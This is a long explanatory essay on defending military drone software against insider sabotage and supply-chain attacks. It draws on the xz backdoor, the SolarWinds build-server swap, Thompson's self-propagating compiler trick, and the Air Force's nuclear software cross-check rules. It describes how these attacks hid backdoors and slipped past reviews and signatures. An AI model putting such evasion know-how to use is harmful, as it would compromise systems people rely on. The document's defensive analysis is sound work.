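An account under the name Jia Tan began making useful contributions in 2021. In 2022 other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer with the right to accept changes and publish releases. Two releases in February and March 2024 contained a hidden backdoor that could let its owner control a server through the server's remote login service.

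Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the xz backdoor that reviewers had missed. He noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to xz, and published a warning on March 29, 2024, before the affected versions had reached most stable Linux systems.

An enforced two-person rule would have made the attack harder, because the original maintainer would have had to approve the changes, but it might not have stopped the attack. The attacker had hidden much of the harmful code in files that looked like test data, which a person cannot usefully read. Part of the attack appeared only in the packaged releases, so a review of the public repository alone could not have revealed all of it. A program can reduce the risk from unreadable files by refusing any that it cannot regenerate from reviewed source.

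Jia Tan's real identity remains unknown. A military program that vets its staff would be harder to join in this way, but drones also run open-source libraries, and the program does not vet the people who maintain those. Within its own team, the program should avoid granting approval rights simply because someone has contributed good work for a couple of years, since a patient attacker can do the same.

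### When both people fail together

Paired control works only if the two people fail independently. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by the nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, warns organizations not to assume that insiders never conspire or that staff follow the security rules. One of its cases is the 1984 assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by two of her own bodyguards. Each guard should have protected her from the other, but they shared a motive.

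Reviewers on a software team can lose this independence without colluding. Each may assume that the other has read the code carefully. Both may also rely on the same security scan or the same summary, perhaps written by an AI reviewer, and miss whatever it left out.

A second reviewer adds less protection when both reviewers rely on the same information. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing a hidden change, though nobody has measured the real figure. Two independent reviewers both miss the change with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so they have a 51% chance of catching it. If they rely on the same summary half the time, and then effectively act as one reviewer, their combined chance falls to 0.5 × 51% + 0.5 × 30%, or about 40%.

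| Number of reviewers | Chance of catching the change if all are independent | Chance if they share one summary half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 40% |
| 3 | 66% | 48% |
| 10 | 97% | 64% |

Adding reviewers soon stops helping much when they share information. Even an unlimited number would catch at most 65% of bad changes, because half the time they would all see only what one reviewer sees. Making the drone program's two reviewers independent would raise the chance of catching a bad change from 40% to 51%, while adding a third who reads the same summary would raise it only to 48%. The program could ask reviewers to read the code before they see any summary or each other's comments, and draw one of them from another team.

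These figures also apply only to a single attempt. If two independent reviewers reject a harmful change but take it for an honest mistake, the insider can try again later with a different change. The chance of getting at least one of two changes through is 1 − 0.51², or 74%. The program should therefore keep a record of suspicious rejected changes and look for patterns by author.

A 51% chance of discovery may still deter an employee who would face prison, but it is much less likely to deter an outsider with a stolen account, who may lose only that account.

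## Checking that the shipped program matches the reviewed source

Reviewers read source code, but the drones run the program that a build machine makes from it. Someone who can alter the program after the review doesn't need to deceive a reviewer.

### The SolarWinds attack

The best-known case came to light in December 2020. Intruders had broken into the server that compiled Orion, software for managing computer networks made by the US company SolarWinds. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped with the investigation, describes a program the intruders left on the server. The program checked every second whether the server was compiling Orion. When it was, the program replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, then restored the original after the ordinary compiler had run. The intruders also made sure that their code caused no build errors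 or warnings, which SolarWinds' developers would have investigated.

In October 2019 the intruders added only test code to a SolarWinds update, according to Krebs on Security (2021). By February 2020 they were inserting the real backdoor, and SolarWinds signed the compromised software and sent it to customers through its own update process. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

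| Control | Would it have stopped the attack? |
|---|---|
| Review of the source code | No. The swap happened on the build server, out of the reviewers' sight |
| The company's signature | No. SolarWinds signed the altered program |
| Customers' signature checks | No. The signature was genuine |
| A provenance record from the same server | Probably not. The record would have named the reviewed source |
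| Build machines that exist for only one job | Perhaps. The intruders would have had to get back in for each build |
| A second build on a clean machine, with a comparison of hashes | Yes, if honest builds always gave identical files |

SolarWinds has since adopted the last two. Its *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* describes build machines that the system creates for one task and then destroys, and parallel builds in three environments. The standard environment signs and stores a record of every step. The validation environment has no internet connection, and only a few staff can use it. The security environment scans the product before release. The company also changed how it compiles all its products so that the same source gives the same output, which lets it compare the parallel builds.

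An intruder would now have to make the same change in more than one environment, including one that cannot be reached from the internet. That is a large improvement, though the description comes from SolarWinds itself and one company still runs all three environments. An administrator with rights in all three could presumably still alter a release. The drone program could avoid this by having a different organization do the second build.

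### Provenance and the SLSA levels

The signing system can use a provenance record to trace an artifact to its approved source, which takes less work than a second build. The record includes the artifact's hash, so it applies to one exact file.

SLSA's *Build* grades how far anyone can rely on such a record. Level 0 has no requirements.

- **Level 1** requires a record, which need not carry a signature. It helps to catch mistakes, such as a build from the wrong source version, but SLSA calls it "trivial to bypass or forge."
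- **Level 2** requires a hosted build platform, rather than a developer's own computer, to create and sign the record. If someone alters the artifact after the build, its hash no longer matches.
- **Level 3** also requires the platform to stop builds from influencing one another, and to keep the key that signs the records away from the build steps. Developers write those steps, so at Level 2 a developer might be able to steal the key and forge a record.

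Level 3 would therefore stop most of what one of the drone program's 12 developers could do to a build, but it does much less against an administrator of the platform. SLSA accepts this limit on the grounds that everyone has to trust some platform, and it recommends trusting only a few and inspecting those closely. It says only that its higher levels would have made an attack like the one on SolarWinds more difficult.

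A provenance record is only as reliable as the machine that signs it. Suppose the machine in the toy example receives HOLD, and an intruder on it swaps in LAND. The machine then signs a false record that it built an artifact with hash 31 from the reviewed source. The signature is valid, the source version has its two approvals, and the artifact's hash is 31. Anyone could spot the swap in the toy, where a correct build leaves the word unchanged. But a real compiler turns readable text into machine code, and nobody knows what hash the reviewed source should give until they compile it themselves.

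In the 2026 keynote *Securing the Software Supply Chain*, Enck called provenance records extremely valuable for investigating an attack afterward but warned that they are not all equal. Many open-source projects create theirs with GitHub Actions, a build service that runs scripts written by each project's developers. Enck's slides report 27,489 vulnerable scripts. An attacker who exploits one may be able to alter an artifact while the service builds it, and the altered artifact would come with a genuine record.

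Special hardware can remove the need to trust the administrator. Kettle, a build system that André Arko and Amean Asad presented in May 2026, compiles software inside a protected area of a processor, and the processor itself signs the provenance (Reproducible Builds, 2026). The drone program would then have to trust the processor's manufacturer instead of its own administrators, which may be a good trade if it suspects an insider.

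### How a reproducible build works

A second build is useful only if honest builds agree. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, gives the standard definition: a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the artifact bit for bit. For the drone program, the process would go as follows:

1. The team fixes the inputs. It records the exact version of the source, the compiler, every library and every setting. Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, keeps such a list for each of its packages.
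2. The team removes anything else that could make two builds differ.
3. At least one other group, on machines the first team doesn't control, builds the same source from the same list.
4. Both groups compute the artifact's hash and compare the results. If they differ, the release waits until somebody has explained why.

The second step requires most of the effort. Many programs contain their build date. In the toy example, suppose the build adds a letter for the day, A for Monday and B for Tuesday. HOLDA has the hash 7 and HOLDB has the hash 8, so honest builds from different days have different hashes, and a reviewer can't tell from the hashes alone whether someone tampered with one. If the build instead always uses the date of the last change to the source, say A, every honest build gives 7. A tampered build, LANDA, gives 32.

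*Nix* (2026), a study of a system for building software, explains two other common reasons why builds of the same source differ. A program may contain the name of the folder in which the compiler ran, and that name differs between computers. The operating system may also list files in no particular order, so a tool that processes them in the order listed can arrange the finished program differently each time. Some programs also differ between builds because they deliberately include random numbers.

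Signatures can also make a build hard to reproduce. Linux can check a signature on each module it loads into its kernel. Reproducible Builds noted in March 2026 that if the build creates a new signing key each time, the result always differs, and if it uses a fixed secret key, outsiders can't repeat the build. The drone program can avoid the problem by comparing unsigned artifacts and adding the signature afterward.

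The rebuilders must also compare their output with the artifact that will go to the drones, because only that comparison can reveal a compromised build machine. A team could build its source twice in a laboratory, get identical results and still ship something else.

Rebuilders need to be independent for the same reason that reviewers do. Suppose each of three build machines has a 10% chance of being under an attacker's control. If those chances are independent, the probability that the attacker controls all three is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If one team administers all three with the same accounts, the probability stays close to 10%. Levsen, who helps run Debian's main rebuilding service, asked others to set up their own, writing "do you really want to put all your trust in me???"

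The comparison is also a weak point, because an insider could alter the machine that reports a match. In the example fleet, the five holders of key shares could each get the hash directly from the rebuilders before taking part in a signature. The rebuilders would need the complete source and the right to use the same compiler, so the government would have to secure both in its contract with the drone's maker. The Air Force already uses bit-for-bit comparison for some nuclear software.

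### How much software is reproducible in 2026

Results vary greatly between kinds of software. The Debian figure below comes from Levsen's slides. The July 2026 report from Reproducible Builds summarizes the studies of Android apps and Python packages, and the project's February report covers Nix and Docker.

| Software | What was rebuilt | Identical to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release, for ordinary PC processors | The packages Debian distributes, as of May 2026 | 97.2% |
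| Nix, a package system that fixes its inputs strictly | More than 80,000 packages | Over 90% |
| F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps | 18,904 app versions that had been reproducible at publication | 78% |
| PyPI, the main store of Python packages | 12,180 popular releases, with two rebuilding tools | 15.4% and 19.1% of rebuilds |
| Docker container images | 2,000 projects on GitHub, of which 56% could be built | 2.7% of those built |

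The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers held the inputs constant to different degrees. But they suggest that reproducibility depends more on whether a community has worked on it than on any technical barrier. Debian's developers, for example, have worked on it for more than a decade.

In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that "Debian must ship reproducible packages." Debian's software now blocks a new package from the next release if the rebuilders can't reproduce it, and blocks an update that makes a reproducible package unreproducible. But the release team can grant exceptions, and older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now. Levsen calls reaching 100% reproducibility "a political decision and nothing technical."

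By his figures, only 82.7% of security updates for Debian's current release were reproducible on PC processors. Only 15 sources failed, so this may mean little, but a military drone program would probably also be tempted to skip the second build when a fix is urgent.

Recent studies mostly attribute unreproducible builds to the tools rather than the programs. *An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open-Source Ecosystems* (Benedetti et al., 2025) tested 4,000 packages from each of six software collections. The share that was reproducible ranged from almost none to all, depending on the collection. Fairly simple changes to settings and build tools brought all six to very high rates, without any work by the packages' developers. On PyPI, the main cause of differences between builds was the timestamps that packaging tools put into archive files, according to earlier research cited in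 *No Snake Oil* (2026). Docker looks harder, since changes to the build settings raised the share of identical images to only 21.3%.

Reproducibility also decays. Of the F-Droid app versions, 17% could no longer be built at all, usually because something they depended on had disappeared. Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, conclude that F-Droid doesn't specify its build environments precisely enough to prevent this. A drone may stay in service for 20 years, so its program should archive the compilers and libraries themselves, and not just a list of their names. (Reproducing an AI model is harder again, since repeating the training rarely gives identical numbers.)

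When an exact match isn't possible, a program can accept a weaker one. *They don't care about this* (2026) distinguishes bit-by-bit reproducibility from semantic reproducibility, which requires only that two artifacts behave identically. The tool presented in *No Snake Oil* ignores differences it classifies as harmless. It accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the Python rebuilds whose source matched, far more than an exact comparison did.

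But somebody has to decide which differences are harmless, and an attacker can hide harmful code in those. For example, about 12,500 PyPI packages include cache files, which hold an already translated copy of the program. Researchers showed in 2026 that an attacker could put harmful code in such a file without changing the readable source, although they found no malware that did so. A tool that ignored cache files would miss this code. The drone program controls its own compiler and settings, so it can reasonably require exact matches.

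### When the compiler is compromised

If every rebuilder used the same compiler, a hidden flaw in it would give them all the same bad artifact. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an extreme version of this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

A compiler is a program, and developers usually compile each new version with the previous one. Thompson imagined a compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this, so he added a second trick. The compiler also detects when it is compiling a new version of itself and inserts both tricks into the result. The attacker can then delete them from the source, and every new compiler built from the clean source with the infected compiler will still carry both.

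Neither source review nor ordinary rebuilding would catch this. In the toy example, everyone who rebuilt the program from HOLD would get LAND, with the same hash of 31. The SolarWinds attackers didn't need to tamper with the compiler, because they could feed it altered source.

David A. Wheeler, a software security researcher, worked out a test called diverse double-compiling in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. It uses a second compiler to check a suspect one. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code, and T the second compiler. A(s) is the program that A produces from s.

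1. Compilers of this kind can regenerate themselves, so A(s) = A. This holds whether A is clean or carries Thompson's tricks.
2. The tester compiles the same source with T, which gives a new compiler, B = T(s). Its bytes differ from A's because T translates differently, but it should behave exactly as the source describes.
3. The tester then uses B to compile the source again, which gives C = B(s).
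4. If A is clean, A and B are two translations of the same source, so they produce the same output from the same input. C = B(s) is therefore identical to A(s), which is A. If A carries the hidden tricks, C lacks them and the two files differ.

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the large and very widely used GCC and a small compiler that had been corrupted on purpose. The method detected the corruption.

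The proof assumes that T does not contain the same hidden tricks, although T may have other faults that don't affect this compilation. It also assumes that the source is really A's source, that A gives the same output each time, and that neither the computers running the test nor the tool comparing the files interferes. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the files may differ without any tampering or match despite it.

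For drones, the practical obstacle is probably getting the compiler's source code, because firmware teams often buy a compiler for their particular processor and the seller may not share its source. The drone program could ask the seller to run the test in front of a government witness. If that isn't possible, the rebuilders could each get their copy of the compiler by a different route. This would reveal that an insider had altered one copy, but not that the seller's compiler was already compromised.

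### Code from outside the team

Most of the code in a modern system comes from people outside the drone program. Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight* gives the example of OpenCV, an open-source image-analysis library that developers use in drones. OpenCV may pass images to machine-learning software that relies on hundreds of other packages. The team's two reviewers check the line that adds a library but almost never read the library's own code.

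AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (July 2026) ties attacks on four open-source packages to one North Korean group, though with only medium confidence. Amazon believes the group wanted money. The attacks hit typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk that September, and axios in March 2026. All four packages came from npm, the main store of JavaScript code, and axios alone had more than 100 million downloads a week. For all but typo-crypto, the attackers deceived a trusted maintainer to get access, then published a harmful update. Systems set to fetch the latest version installed it automatically. According to the security firm Wiz, the attack on debug and chalk reached roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

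A flight computer probably runs no JavaScript, but the screens at a ground station and the tools in the pipeline might. The group used scripts that run automatically when someone installs a package, so a compromised package that only the test tools need could still run code on the build machine, where it might alter the drone's firmware.

North Korean attacks have also extended beyond npm. In August, Poireault's *North Korean Hackers Tied to Rust Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported that researchers had linked a backdoor in Rust packages to earlier North Korean attacks. Developers do use Rust for firmware. In November, The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) described a much larger campaign.

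The drone program has several defenses, each with a cost:

- It can lock every package to one exact version and hash, so that a new release never enters a build by itself. Enck recommends this for finished applications, but a locked package also misses security fixes until somebody updates it.
- It can wait before adopting a new version. A week's delay would have avoided the debug and chalk attack. It would not have been enough for the xz backdoor, which went unnoticed for about a month.
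- It can build packages from their public source instead of downloading finished ones, on machines without internet access. This defeats an attacker who publishes a harmful package without changing the source.
- It can use fewer packages, which is often the most effective measure and the least popular with developers.

Debian is also closing the gap that the xz attacker used between packaged releases and public repositories. Debaudit, a service announced in March 2026, checks whether the source that Debian packages matches the original project's source. Rebuilding starts from the packaged source, so it would not find such a difference.

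A list of components, which US policy has promoted since SolarWinds, helps people check whether their software contains a package after someone has found a problem in it. Before the xz backdoor was discovered, such a list would have shown xz as an ordinary component. A high SLSA level doesn't rule out such a backdoor either, because an artifact's level is independent of the levels of the packages inside it.

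Some newer techniques would also go undetected in a careful review of a single package. Amazon has seen attackers split harmful behavior among several packages that each look harmless. Other attackers publish a clean package that fetches instructions from a server they control, so it can turn harmful later without a new release. A drone that can't reach the internet is less exposed to this second technique, but its ground station may have internet access.

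### Malicious source gives a matching build

Reproducible builds do not catch malicious source code. If a developer gets LAND past the reviewers, three independent rebuilders will all produce LAND, agree on the hash of 31, and report no problem. Levsen likewise notes that building insecure software reproducibly does not make it secure.

In the earlier example, two independent reviewers had a 51% chance of noticing a hidden change. Rebuilding doesn't change that figure, however many rebuilders there are, but it removes the insider's easier option of changing the program after review. He has to put the harmful lines in the repository under some account's name, where a colleague can read them before release and an investigator can find them afterward.

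## Having a separate organization search for sabotage

Even when an insider has to leave harmful code in the repository, someone still has to recognize it. The program's own reviewers work alongside the insider and mostly look for honest mistakes. For nuclear weapons, the US Air Force brings in a second organization and tells it to consider that the first may have sabotaged the software.

The rules are in a Department of the Air Force manual, *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (DAFMAN 91-119, 2020). The Air Force last changed it in August 2022. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* reports that over 80 experts later met for three days to rewrite it. The meeting took place in June 2025, and the new version was expected that year, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety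 Design Criteria* (2025). No new version seems to have appeared, so the 2022 text is probably still in force.

### Which software gets the strictest review

The manual is organized around critical signals, such as the commands to arm, launch or release a weapon and the "safing" command that makes it safe again. Software is nuclear critical if it can start or alter one of these signals, or block the safing command. A component does not count if it only passes along an encrypted command that it cannot read or meaningfully change.

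The nuclear weapons branch of the Air Force Safety Center decides which of three checks a piece of software needs:

- In regression testing, the developers usually rerun existing tests after a change that is unlikely to affect critical signals.
- In a Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation, an independent organization checks that the software does what the safety rules require. This applies to many navigation components and much test equipment.
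- In a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, an independent organization also checks that the software does nothing else. This applies to nuclear critical software and to anything that shares its memory.

The cross-check is the only one of these in which reviewers look for malicious intent. The other two treat any defect as an accident.

### How the cross-check works

1. The program office chooses the reviewing organization, and the safety branch must approve it. The reviewers must be managerially, financially and technically independent of the developers, and the two cannot belong to the same company. If both are government bodies, they may not share a manager below the head of a major command or agency.
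2. The reviewers write their own tests, which must "actively seek out sabotage or unintended actions." They may see the developers' tests for sabotage only after writing their own. The safety branch approves the plan.
3. They assemble their own tools, getting them from the original suppliers wherever possible. The developers provide only what the reviewers need to duplicate their setup.
4. They examine the source code itself and may not rely on documents alone. If the developers have modified certified software, the reviewers also analyze every component that connects to it.
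5. They run the software on production-equivalent hardware, or a demonstrably equivalent simulation, with realistic data.
6. They recompile the source and compare the result bit for bit with the version the developers delivered, as in a reproducible build.
7. They report each defect without revealing which test found it. If a defect looks like sabotage, they must report it directly to the safety branch.

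Reviewers keep their tests secret because a developer who knows them can write harmful code that passes. Reviewers sign nondisclosure agreements, and the developers may not hire a former reviewer to work on the same program for three years or the length of the latest release cycle, whichever is longer. The former reviewer can still work for the same company on something else. No similar rule covers developers who become reviewers, so unless the program adds one, a developer could end up reviewing his own code.

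Direct reporting protects against a saboteur or an embarrassed manager in the program office. But the manual also advises reviewers to send all defect reports to that office, with no exception for suspected sabotage. A drone program that copies the rule should add one.

Reviewers "should" make the bit-for-bit comparison, but the manual uses "shall" for firm requirements. A separate firm requirement allows only the certified version to be fielded. Hardware gets less protection because the companion design manual, amended by the Department of the Air Force (2023), does not require the safety branch to check that manufacturers built components as designed. For custom chips, however, reviewers must confirm that the production chip matches its source code.

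### Buying compilers blind

Because both organizations should use the same tools, an independent rebuild cannot reveal a backdoor that the supplier put in every copy of the compiler.

The manual requires developers to acquire compilers through "blind buys", or in some other way that keeps the seller and any attacker from recognizing that the tools are for a nuclear weapon. A hostile supplier then can't send a special version to the missile's developers. It would have to put the backdoor in the product that everyone gets, where other customers might find it.

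This rule is clever but hard to follow for long, because support requests and license renewals could reveal the buyer, and a compiler for an unusual processor may have only a handful of customers. The manual does not require the compiler itself to be certified. Reviewers also do not have to check how the developers bought the compiler if a supply-chain risk plan covers it.

### Rules that leave less room for hidden code

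A cross-check has to establish that something cannot happen, which is much harder than showing that something works. A company's research proposal, listed by Inknowvation, gives the example of a missile that must not launch without authorization codes. Testers can easily confirm that valid codes trigger a simulated launch. To confirm by testing that nothing else does, they would have to try every other possible input. If a hidden launch command depended on one 64-bit number, a machine trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

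The manual's design rules make the reviewers' job easier. Software may not contain unused code, and the preferred check is to record which statements run during testing. Lines that run only on a secret trigger would show up as never having run, though a careful saboteur might evade this check by giving every harmful line an ordinary use as well. The software may not modify its own instructions, and it must occupy the same memory locations every time it runs. Developers may use open-source code only after fully reviewing it, which would rule out most of the libraries in a typical drone.

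Other rules limit what altered software could do. The software may not store a usable copy of the pattern that prearms the weapon, and may assemble the pattern only after an operator acts. It may launch or release the weapon only after two distinct human actions, but a single action must be enough to cancel.

The manual also protects against accidents. If a program stored "hold" as 0 and "fire" as 1, a single flipped bit would turn one into the other. The manual requires any two valid commands to differ in at least three bits, so that even two flipped bits can't turn one into another.

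### Keeping frequent updates away from the critical part

The manual sets no time limit for a cross-check, but nobody could search a whole weapon for sabotage every week. Attachment 2, which the Air Force added in 2022, therefore allows continuous delivery for software that cannot affect the critical part. Software that needs either kind of independent review may not be released this way, because continuous delivery would bypass the reviewers. The Pentagon's 2026 instruction on mission software takes the opposite approach and says that tests should not be final gates.

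The attachment sets out how to separate the two kinds of software:

- The critical software runs on its own processor, or in a part of memory that the operating system closes to other programs.
- It takes no data or commands from the frequently updated software.
- It sends out status information by itself over a one-way connection. The other software can't request this information, because a request would be an input.
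- Critical signals that leave the protected part are encrypted, and the other software has no means of decrypting them.

The independent reviewers check this design, the release process and the regression tests once. The tests then run automatically on every release. The program should add resources to speed them up rather than cut them to meet a deadline. The safety branch should then allow regular updates without certifying each one. The branch can still order a new cross-check of unchanged critical software if many small changes accumulate around that software.

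The example drones could follow this pattern with two computers. The flight computer would get weekly updates, while a small arming computer would control the warhead and be updated perhaps once a year. The operator's encrypted arming command would pass through the flight computer's radio software, which could block it but not forge it. An insider who got harmful code onto the flight computer could then make all 2,000 drones land or crash, but couldn't arm them.

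The separation would be weaker for one-way attack drones, because their flight computer also does the aiming. After the operator arms a drone, bad flight software could steer it to the wrong place. The arming computer would need its own way of finding its position to disable the warhead outside an approved area. The manual similarly requires nuclear weapons to validate the target's location before enabling the fuze.

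### Whether such reviews find sabotage

The Air Force has years of experience with these reviews on Minuteman III, its land-based nuclear missile. *NSCCA/NSATE* (2021), an Air Force notice on HigherGov, lists assessing that there has been "no intentional/unintentional sabotage" as one purpose of the work. There appears to be no public record of a review that found sabotage. The Air Force would probably keep such a discovery secret, and it's possible that nobody has attempted sabotage. Unless the number of attempts is known, even a long run of clean reviews reveals little about how many saboteurs the reviewers would catch.

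The best public comparison is a civilian center that the UK arranged for the Chinese company Huawei to open in 2010. Specialists there examined Huawei's telecommunications equipment for security risks. The center belongs to Huawei's UK subsidiary, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), so on paper it is much less independent than a nuclear reviewer. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* reports that auditors nevertheless found no major concern about the center's ability to operate independently of Huawei's headquarters.

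The center found many flaws. The board's 2019 report described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering but did not attribute them to Chinese state interference, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). About ten years after the center opened, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported that work to match Huawei's programs to their source code was progressing as expected, though reviewers kept finding new problems.

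This is decent evidence that outside reviewers with access to the source find serious flaws the developer has missed or left in place, but not that they can tell which flaws are deliberate. A saboteur can make a deliberate flaw look like a mistake, and it will be hard to pick out in software with hundreds of real mistakes. War on the Rocks goes further and argues that nobody can check every line of nuclear software and every state it could enter. That is probably right for a large system, and it is a good reason to keep the critical part small.

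### What a drone program could copy

The Minuteman III contract gives a rough idea of what a full review costs. The Department of War's notice of the award to Peraton lists a maximum of $360.42 million over 18 years. By June 2026 the Air Force had committed about $56 million, according to HigherGov's *FA820721D1001*. That is nearly $11 million a year.

Spread over 2,000 drones, $11 million a year comes to about $5,500 each. If a drone cost $35,000, the review would add almost 16% of its price every year. Having five specialists review only the arming software, at an assumed $300,000 a year each including overheads, would cost $750 per drone per year.

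Running the arming software on a separate computer would also save time. Suppose a cross-check takes three months. If the arming software changes once a year, only one release a year has to wait. If all the software ran together on one computer, each of the 52 weekly releases would need a cross-check.

| Element of the manual | Could the drone program adopt it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reporting of suspected sabotage | Yes, once it names a recipient outside the program | Very little |
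| Independent rebuild and comparison | Yes, for every release | Setting up the second build, then perhaps hours per release |
| Secret tests | Yes | Developers learn less from each defect report |
| Source review for sabotage | For arming and weapon-release software | Several specialists, and months for each change |
| Separate processor for critical software | In a new design; a refit may be impractical | Extra hardware, weight and power in every drone |
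| Three-year hiring bar | Perhaps | A smaller pool of people willing to take the job |
| Blind purchase of compilers | Only for widely sold compilers | Less help from the supplier |

The first two are inexpensive, so the program has little excuse for leaving them out. The source review is the most valuable, because only it might catch sabotage that the program's own reviewers had approved. It also depends on people who are hard to find. The Air Force awarded the Minuteman III contract without competition because it believed only one company could do the work. Peraton said it had supported the missile for over 45 years, according to WashingtonExec's *Peraton Inks $360M Air Force Contract for ICBM System* (2021).

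Northrop Grumman held the previous review contract, which ExecutiveBiz valued at $99.1 million. But it is also building Sentinel, the missile due to replace Minuteman III, so under the manual it can't review its own Sentinel software. In March 2026 the Air Force was still asking companies about options for that review, according to SamSearch's *Nuclear Surety Cross Check Analysis (NSCCA)* (2026). A month later, SamSearch's *Nuclear Surety Cross Check Analysis (NSCCA) for ASIC* (2026) carried a similar request for Sentinel's custom chips. If nuclear missile programs have trouble attracting reviewers, dozens of drone programs could not all hire good ones at once.

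### Extending the standard to autonomous weapons

The main argument for holding autonomous weapons to the nuclear standard is that they can select and attack a target without further action by a person. The nuclear rules rely on a human safeguard that these weapons lack. A nuclear weapon needs two deliberate human actions before release, so bad software also has to get around a person. One hidden change could also affect 2,000 autonomous weapons at once, and conventional programs have no general rule requiring anyone outside the development team to look for sabotage.

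Having a separate organization search for sabotage adds cost and delay, which are particular drawbacks in a war where the enemy changes its jamming every few weeks. Minuteman III does not have to adapt nearly that quickly.

Nuclear missiles and drones also need protection from different failures. Under the manual, a weapon that fails to launch is unreliable but not generally unsafe, so the software reverts to a safe state when it detects a serious fault. That is sensible for a nuclear missile, but an insider working for an enemy might want to make every drone land during an attack, and a cross-check that followed the manual closely would not test for this. Reviewers for a drone program would also have to test that the software "must not disable itself without a valid reason," which is a vaguer requirement than "must not launch without codes."

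Machine learning causes the most trouble. The manual says reviewers should find all source code intelligible and easy to audit, but a model that recognizes targets consists largely of learned numbers, which nobody can read for intent. In the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls AI "unassurable" for nuclear command and argues that isolation works best. A drone force would also want to update its target recognition software more than most of its other software, but Attachment 2 forbids critical software to take input from anything delivered continuously. Applied literally, the standard would prohibit most weapons that choose targets with a frequently retrained model. Some opponents of autonomous weapons would welcome that result, but a force that has already decided to field them is unlikely to adopt the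 standard on those terms.

A partial extension looks more realistic. The arming computer would get the full cross-check and treat the target-recognition model as untrusted. It would accept one simple request from the model, to attack at a given location, and refuse it unless the location and time fell within limits a commander had set through a separate channel. This would break the ban on input from frequently updated software, but the manual already lets critical software take data from some equipment that the Air Force has not certified, provided the software validates every bit. A compromised model could still choose the wrong target inside the permitted area, but it could not send the fleet to attack elsewhere as long as the arming computer had its own reliable position fix.

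## Keeping and using the signing keys

Reviews, rebuilds and searches for sabotage all produce evidence about a release, but a drone receives very little of it and checks only a signature. Anyone who can use the production signing key can skip the earlier controls, so the program has to protect both the key and every way to request a signature.

### The life of a key

A careful program creates its most important key at a key ceremony, a meeting that follows a written script in front of witnesses. For the example fleet it might go like this:

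1. Staff take a new hardware security module (HSM) out of a sealed bag, check its serial number against the supplier's record, and connect it to a computer that has never been on a network.
2. The HSM generates the key pair from its own source of randomness. The signing key never appears on a screen or a disk.
3. Each witness writes down the hash of the public key. The drone's manufacturer later compares this hash with the key it installs, so an insider can't substitute his own public key on the way to the factory.
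4. Staff copy the signing key in encrypted form to a second HSM, lock the two devices in different places, and sign the record.

The best-known ceremonies protect the key at the top of the internet's domain name system. ICANN, the organization that coordinates the system, streams them publicly, and at least three of seven trusted outsiders must take part before the HSM will work. In February 2020 staff postponed a ceremony because they couldn't open a safe. A drone program would probably keep its ceremonies closed, but it can invite outside witnesses.

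Anyone who can read an ordinary key file can copy it without leaving a trace. NSA and CISA report that attackers have broken into pipelines using exposed secrets, a category that includes private keys. An HSM guards against copying by creating signatures internally, and many models erase the key if someone opens the case.

The key from the ceremony should be a root key, which stays offline and signs only certificates for the working keys that sign releases. If each certificate lasts a year, the program brings out the root key once a year to approve a new working key (rotation), and a thief who steals a working key can use it for at most a year. If the program discovers the theft, it can revoke the certificate sooner. The Update Framework, a published design for software updates, uses more key roles than these two.

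A revocation notice has to reach every drone, and a drone in a storage container may keep accepting the stolen key for months. Expiry works without a notice, but only if the drone has a clock that an attacker can't set back. Revoking a key may also invalidate good software that it signed, so the program should have a copy of the current release signed with a different key before it sends the notice.

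### When the signing service signs anything

An insider does not need to steal the key if the signing service will sign whatever the pipeline submits. In 2012, intruders obtained valid Adobe signatures on two malicious programs. Adobe reported that its keys were in HSMs in secure facilities and that nobody extracted them. The intruders had taken over a build server that was allowed to request signatures, and used it to submit their programs in the same way as genuine Adobe software. Adobe revoked the certificate for everything signed after July 10 of that year.

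The HSM worked correctly throughout. Like the drone, it can't tell whether a file is the one that people meant to approve.

The signing service should therefore refuse any file without a provenance record that leads back to an approved source version. The build system's account may submit a file but should never count as an approver. The administrators who run the build system should not be able to edit these rules, or a single stolen administrator account would be enough to get an unapproved file signed.

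Counting signatures can also reveal misuse of the key. If the program releases once a week, with one artifact per release, the production key should create 52 signatures a year. Someone outside the pipeline can compare the HSM's own log with the list of releases and investigate any extra signatures. This catches misuse only afterward, and it misses an insider who swaps the file in a scheduled release, because the count stays the same.

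### What the signers need to see

Adding human signers helps only if they can tell what they are signing. In February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion, although several people had to approve large transfers. Attackers, whom the FBI identified as North Korean, had compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, the company that supplied the approval software. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer on their screens and approved a different one.

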